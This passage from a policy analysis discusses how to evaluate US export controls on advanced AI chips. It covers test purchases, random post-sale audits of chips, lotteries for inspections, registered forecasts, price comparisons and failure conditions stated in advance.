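Since a direct count of misuse is unlikely to work, an evaluator could measure the steps leading to it. Each step provides more observations than the final harm, and finding that a rule had no effect at one step can be decisive. For example, if restricted users have as much computing power after a rule as they would have had without it, the rule cannot have reduced misuse by denying them computing power. Finding an effect at one step is less conclusive, because the effect may disappear at the next.

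Estimates for different steps also have to describe the same buyers. Suppose a study of resellers finds that a control cut smuggling by half, and a study of military documents finds that 30 per cent of AI projects need advanced chips. Multiplying the two would be a mistake if military buyers outbid everyone else for the remaining chips, because their supply would then fall by less than half.

Test purchases could measure one step fairly directly. Investigators would pose as restricted customers, approach a random sample of chip sellers or data centres, and record how many agreed to a deal. If 30 per cent agreed before a rule and 15 per cent afterwards, about 120 approaches in each round would meet the two statistical standards. The test purchases would take months, whereas detecting a halving of rare attacks would take 23.5 years.

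Investigators could test the new rental rule in the same way. Under that rule, data centres are expected to check whether a customer has a parent company in a restricted country. An investigator could apply to rent through a third-country company with ownership records that point to such a parent, and see whether the data centre noticed the connection.

A test purchase measures whether a seller will deal with a stranger, but serious smugglers may deal only with people they know. Sellers may also become suspicious after the first few cases, so offers could fall only because sellers had learned to recognise investigators. Using the same script in each round, with new investigators and a fresh sample of sellers, would reduce this problem. American investigators would have little access to sellers in mainland China, so the results would mostly cover sellers along the smuggling route.

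BIS could audit controlled chips after their sale by drawing serial numbers at random from all those shipped by exporters to the five countries and sending unannounced inspectors to look for them. The share missing would estimate the true violation rate among those chips.

The same audits would show what share of missing chips ordinary investigations detect. If the audits found that 5 per cent of 200,000 chips, or about 10,000, were missing, and ordinary investigations had detected 1,000 of these, the detection rate would be 10 per cent. BIS could then use that rate to correct its other statistics, at least for that year and type of goods.

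To detect a fall from 5 to 2.5 per cent in the share of chips that are missing, inspectors would need about 900 independent checks in each round, roughly half of all the end-use checks BIS made in fiscal 2025. Checking many chips at each site would require fewer visits, but chips at one site tend to disappear together, so 900 chips in ten data centres would be much weaker evidence than 900 chips in 900 places. BIS could make agreement to random audits a condition of the new licences, and fewer owners would then refuse entry.

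To cover remote access, auditors would have to sample customer accounts as well as machines.

BIS could also randomise part of its enforcement. If it had 300 data centres to inspect and could visit only 100 this year, it could choose the 100 by lottery and later compare violations in the two groups. The comparison would show whether inspections improve compliance, and the lottery would add little expense because BIS has to leave most sites until later anyway. The comparison would not show whether the underlying rule was worthwhile, since both groups would be subject to it.

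Forecasts registered before a rule takes effect could help estimate what would have happened without it. Experts would predict how many advanced chips China will have in two years, with and without the rule. Only one forecast can be checked against events, but the other at least records what informed people expected before they knew the result. Forecasters could still do this for existing rental arrangements before the February 2027 deadline.

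Such forecasts are only as reliable as the forecasters' record on similar questions. The Center for a New American Security's 2023 forecast of chip smuggling in 2024, for example, was less than a tenth of its later median estimate. If errors of this size are normal, a gap of 20 per cent between a forecast and the outcome would be no evidence about a rule's effect. Registered forecasts may be more useful for holding people to their claims, since an official who predicts a large fall in rented computing power cannot later say the rule was only meant to send a signal.

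### Rules whose benefits nobody can measure

One can accept these statistical limits and still defend the rules, because prevented misuse leaves no direct record. A laboratory that gives up a project because it can't get chips doesn't appear in any database, and if a rule deterred every terrorist attack, the data would show only that there were no attacks.

The argument is stronger for catastrophes. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that would kill a million people, and a rule halves that chance, the rule would save an average of 5,000 lives a year, far more than many policies with well-measured benefits. By the earlier formula, confirming this would take about 4,700 years of attack records from before the rule and another 4,700 from after it, so a government that required such proof would never act against the worst risks.

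This is a good reason not to treat a lack of measurable benefit as proof of failure. But it doesn't show that any particular rule works, because the estimate of 5,000 lives comes entirely from assuming that the rule halves the risk. Someone could assume the same of a useless rule, or of the rule's repeal. A supporter of chip sales to China could argue that dependence on American hardware gives the US government influence that makes a catastrophe less likely, and counting catastrophes couldn't disprove that either. The costs to exporters are easier to observe than any reduction in risk.

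Such rules therefore still need the stated failure conditions that Kilcrease recommends. These conditions can apply to the steps before the harm. BIS could announce that it will reconsider the November 2026 rule if random audits in 2028 find more than 5 per cent of chips missing, or if test customers with restricted parent companies can still rent computing power above the limit from a third of data centres. A training-compute threshold could be judged to have failed if a model far below it performed a dangerous task that lawmakers had expected only larger models to manage.

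Researchers can also use prices to test whether a control deters smuggling. If smuggling is risky, smugglers will charge more to do it, and a restricted chip will cost more in Shanghai than in Singapore. If that difference shrank to little more than the cost of shipping while demand stayed strong, it would be hard to argue that the control still deterred smugglers.

The conditions should match what the rule can plausibly achieve. The American Action Forum argues that Cold War controls delayed countries from acquiring technology but didn't prevent it, and that policymakers should expect chip controls to slow China's progress, not stop it. A government with that aim could state how many months of delay it expects and in which abilities. It would then have to say in advance whether a delay of, for instance, three months would be enough to justify the rule.

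If BIS published such conditions, a foreign government that wanted a control repealed could try to make it look like it had failed, perhaps by displaying smuggled chips, and smugglers could learn which routes investigators were measuring. BIS could reduce these risks by giving the exact figures confidentially to Congress or to its auditors at the Government Accountability Office before the rule takes effect, and publishing them after the evaluation.
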